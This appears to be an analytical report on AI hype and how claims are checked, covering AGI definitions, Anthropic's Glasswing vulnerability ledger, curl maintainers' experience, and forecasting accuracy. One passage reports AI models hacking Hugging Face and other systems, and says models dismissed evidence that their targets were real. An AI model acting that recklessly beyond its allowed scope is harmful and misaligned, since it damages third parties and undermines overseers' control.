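On 21 January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump at the announcement of Stargate, a plan to build AI infrastructure, and said that "AGI is coming very, very soon." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term that helps technology companies win investment and public spending while avoiding accountability. Hanna and Bender point out that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to build AGI, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

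OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives a comparison group and a set of tasks. But the definition doesn't specify how to measure performance on those tasks or who would measure it, so nobody can check the claim that "AGI is coming" the way Martínez checked the percentile.

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump said the United States would officially call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" from then on. In the same passage he rejected international control of it. There is little evidence that company marketing led to the new name. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, guesses that Trump disliked the word "artificial" because it sounds fake. If so, the name reflects Trump's taste in words, and we can infer little from it about what the US government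 thinks AI can do.

### Claude Mythos and the software flaws

In spring 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, a claim outsiders could partly check. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. It also said it had already identified "thousands" of serious flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

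About 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Anthropic was opening the project to about 150 more organisations. Outsiders can't see most of this work, because companies like Microsoft or Cisco can fix flaws in their own code without telling anyone. They can see the open-source part, and in May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of what it had found there and what had happened to each report.

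Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has been the most persistent checker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 2 November ledger with the one from early September.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
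| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | about 1,660 |

Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and marked only 15 more as fixed. Garrity called the numbers "damning".

The share of flaws fixed depends on what is counted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found the individual numbers correct. But the dashboard also counts 629 flaws for which maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, have published a fix. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. According to the dashboard, Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers.

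| Counted as fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" | 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4% |
| 629 with a published fix | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no fix. The first row mostly reflects a backlog of possible flaws awaiting review at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

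The trade press reported the lowest figure and got it slightly wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the share fixed at less than 0.5%. It also gives the 4,866 flaws awaiting a fix as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid entries in the ledger, but they are 92% of those entries and almost 13% of all 37,966 findings.

### Whether the flaws were real

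Anthropic reports that outside security firms checked 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and that 94.2% of those were valid, so roughly 6,000 are confirmed. Nobody knows the rate for the rest, and it could be lower if the firms started with the most promising ones.

Garrity doubts the figure because Anthropic has marked so many findings as duplicates or withdrawn them. Duplicates are weak evidence against the figure, because Anthropic counts them as valid and a flaw that someone else has already reported probably exists. They better support Garrity's other complaint, that findings sit in the queue so long that other people find and fix them first.

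The results were less impressive for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has published what happened to the reports he received. In May Anthropic sent him five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, and after hours of checking he was left with one low-severity flaw. By November Anthropic had sent 45 reports, of which 34 were public. Of the public reports, Stenberg had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still waiting. About a quarter of the 25 he had judged were real vulnerabilities.

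That is far from 94%, although curl is only one project. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even when the maintainer decides not to fix it, while Stenberg was asking whether an attacker could use the flaw. A lack of human review may explain more of the gap. Since October, maintainers have been able to request findings from Anthropic's scanner that no person has reviewed, and the company had sent out nearly 5,000 of these.

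Severity is a weak point too. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers' share held for all of the roughly 6,000 confirmed findings, about 3,000 would be serious. The claim of "thousands" would then be true by November, but that doesn't show it was true when Anthropic made it in April.

Mythos finds real flaws in large numbers, and Garrity accepts that AI is an effective tool for this. Anthropic also reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But the ledger, the curl reports and these CyberGym scores don't include any human experts, so they can't show how Mythos compares with "most security experts". A direct test would give human experts and the model the same code and the same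 amount of time.

### How dangerous the flaws were

Garrity also tests whether the flaws are useful to attackers. By 9 November, Garrity had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Under the heading "The Danger Narrative Isn't Adding Up", Garrity takes this as evidence that the project's launch exaggerated the threat.

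The count of two exploited flaws is weak evidence. Glasswing aims to find flaws before attackers do, so success would also produce a low number. The count covers only flaws that defenders found and disclosed, so it omits any that attackers found with an AI and kept secret. The 0.5% is a better measure of what the public has gained so far, but it omits any flaws the partner companies fixed privately.

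The burden on maintainers is better documented. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Drew Todd reports that experts say AI speeds up finding flaws, but fixing them remains the bottleneck.

KIberblick's author also has a conflict of interest, because he runs a small AI scanner. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each checked and documented before a maintainer saw it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These are his own figures and the scale is tiny, but they suggest that maintainers are much more likely to fix flaws that have been checked before they are reported.

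### A call to distrust the companies

On the day of Trump's UN speech, *MIT Technology Review* published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a column by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The Turkish news site bianet translated it as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026). The column opens with the Mythos claim but dates it to the end of April, about three weeks after it was made.

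Gebru and Bender argue, according to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), that company claims tend to become less convincing once independent specialists examine them. They therefore want policymakers to listen to those specialists and not rely on press releases. Besides Mythos, they discuss claims about AI models that broke into other organisations' computers and claims about mathematics.

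In the first of the break-ins, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. Gebru and Bender report that security experts blamed OpenAI's carelessness and its failure to follow basic security practice, rather than software acting on its own. They argue that phrases such as "rogue models" draw attention away from the companies responsible.

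Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports part of this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also found that the models dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and it judged their behaviour reckless. A regulator would want to know about both Anthropic's mistake and the models' behaviour.

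The column is weakest on mathematics. Gebru and Bender write that mathematicians were at first impressed by OpenAI's model Astra, then decided its results were less new than they had seemed. But eleven days before the column, 25 Fields Medallists had stated in a letter hostile to the companies that language models can now solve major outstanding problems. Two weeks after the column, OpenAI released its 700 papers. The column's complaint about credit has held up better. It cites a statement by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggesting that OpenAI had borrowed and misattributed other people's work, and Calegari also criticised the attribution in the October papers.

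Anyone who took the column's advice and asked mathematicians would therefore have learned that the capability was real, though the column gives a different impression. The advice is still good. The column is also right that mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers, which is a reason not to assume equal progress in law or medicine.

### What people expected AI to do

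Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people expected less from AI than it delivered. If hype had misled the public, they should have expected more. Todd, who writes about the prospects of AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

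| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
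| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

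The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus, who had been right to object to the reading-test headlines in 2018, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

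Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Second, Todd misread growth curves. Suppose a model's score on a new benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10% after another 18 months. If the score instead doubles every six months, it will reach 32%, about three times the prediction.

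Forecasters underestimated what models could do but got the effect on the economy about right. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### Missed deadlines

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. It tracks 11 prominent public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September 2026 had come true, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

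The difference comes mostly from which predictions each one picked and how it scored them. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to remember predictions for being extreme. It also gives no credit to predictions that come true late. By Todd's rule, a company leader who is right about the direction but wrong by a year would miss nearly every deadline. Someone who reads only about missed deadlines could reasonably conclude that AI is not progressing, even as benchmark scores pass every forecast on the panel.

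Todd's sample is also small, and all of its questions cover the same 18 months. If the whole field progresses faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so these misses are closer to one surprise than to five. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, though he includes some of his own worst ones. He says his estimate of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

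### What the forecasts show about corrections

Todd's scoring doesn't record what forecasters had read, so it can't show that years of debunking taught people to expect too little. Forecasters who had never heard of Martínez or the MIT withdrawal might have been just as wrong. Superforecasters usually start from how often things have happened in the past, which would make them slow to predict a sudden acceleration whatever the press reported. The researchers who gave the 2054 estimate presumably knew more about AI than newspaper readers did, and they were off by almost 30 years.

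The public's forecasts are particularly hard to interpret because few people outside the field have heard of FrontierMath, and a low guess may only show that the question was unfamiliar. The same person could also expect little progress on a mathematics benchmark and still trust a chatbot to find court cases. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* trusted a system that couldn't do the job, and asking them to forecast next year's scores would not have revealed their misplaced trust.

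Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read an AI claim, the same claim with its correction, or an unrelated article, then asking them all what current models can do and what the next ones will do. The general experiments on corrections suggest that a correction would move beliefs about current models partly back towards the truth. They give no reason to think it would leave beliefs about future models unchanged. One untested guess is that a reader who learns that GPT-4 was nearer the middle of the bar exam candidates than the top may well expect less of GPT-5 too, although Martínez's analysis gives no reason to.

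### The dispute over hype and complacency

The newsletter Understanding AI describes two extremes in the argument about AI. One group expects human-level AI soon, and some of its members expect human extinction soon after. The other group thinks AI is overhyped and practically useless. Most of the critics in this report belong to neither group.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2023 criticised the use of professional exams to evaluate AI, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. If they are right, they think drastic policies designed to stop a superintelligence could do harm, and they would rather make institutions more resilient. In September 2025 they renamed the AI Snake Oil newsletter and moved away from writing about AI's present-day effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as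 normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view.

Todd's results fit this position better than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor predict roughly this combination of rapid benchmark gains and little visible effect on GDP or jobs. Someone who expects a sudden transformation in 2028 would predict the same for 2026, so the scores so far can't settle which view is right.

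Some critics think that AI companies describe their products as dangerous to sell them, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the people who run these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers, in which more than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or higher. This appears to be the same survey that produced the 2054 estimate for the mathematics problem, so experts can underestimate AI progress over the next two years and still be very worried about what comes later.

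Alexander argues convincingly that the leaders are sincere, at least those who gave their warnings before their companies existed. But people can overstate a claim they sincerely believe, and Merchant's complaint is about consequences. He thinks fear of extinction puts Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make enormous profits, whatever their leaders believe.

Anthropic's motive matters less to policymakers than it seems to, because its claim can be checked without knowing the motive. "This model is dangerous because it finds software flaws better than most experts" is a capability claim, like "GPT-4 passes the bar exam", and can be checked in the same way. Stenberg did this for curl by reading the reports one at a time. Officials did not need to decide whether Anthropic was advertising or sounding an alarm before asking for the same check on more projects, with human experts included.
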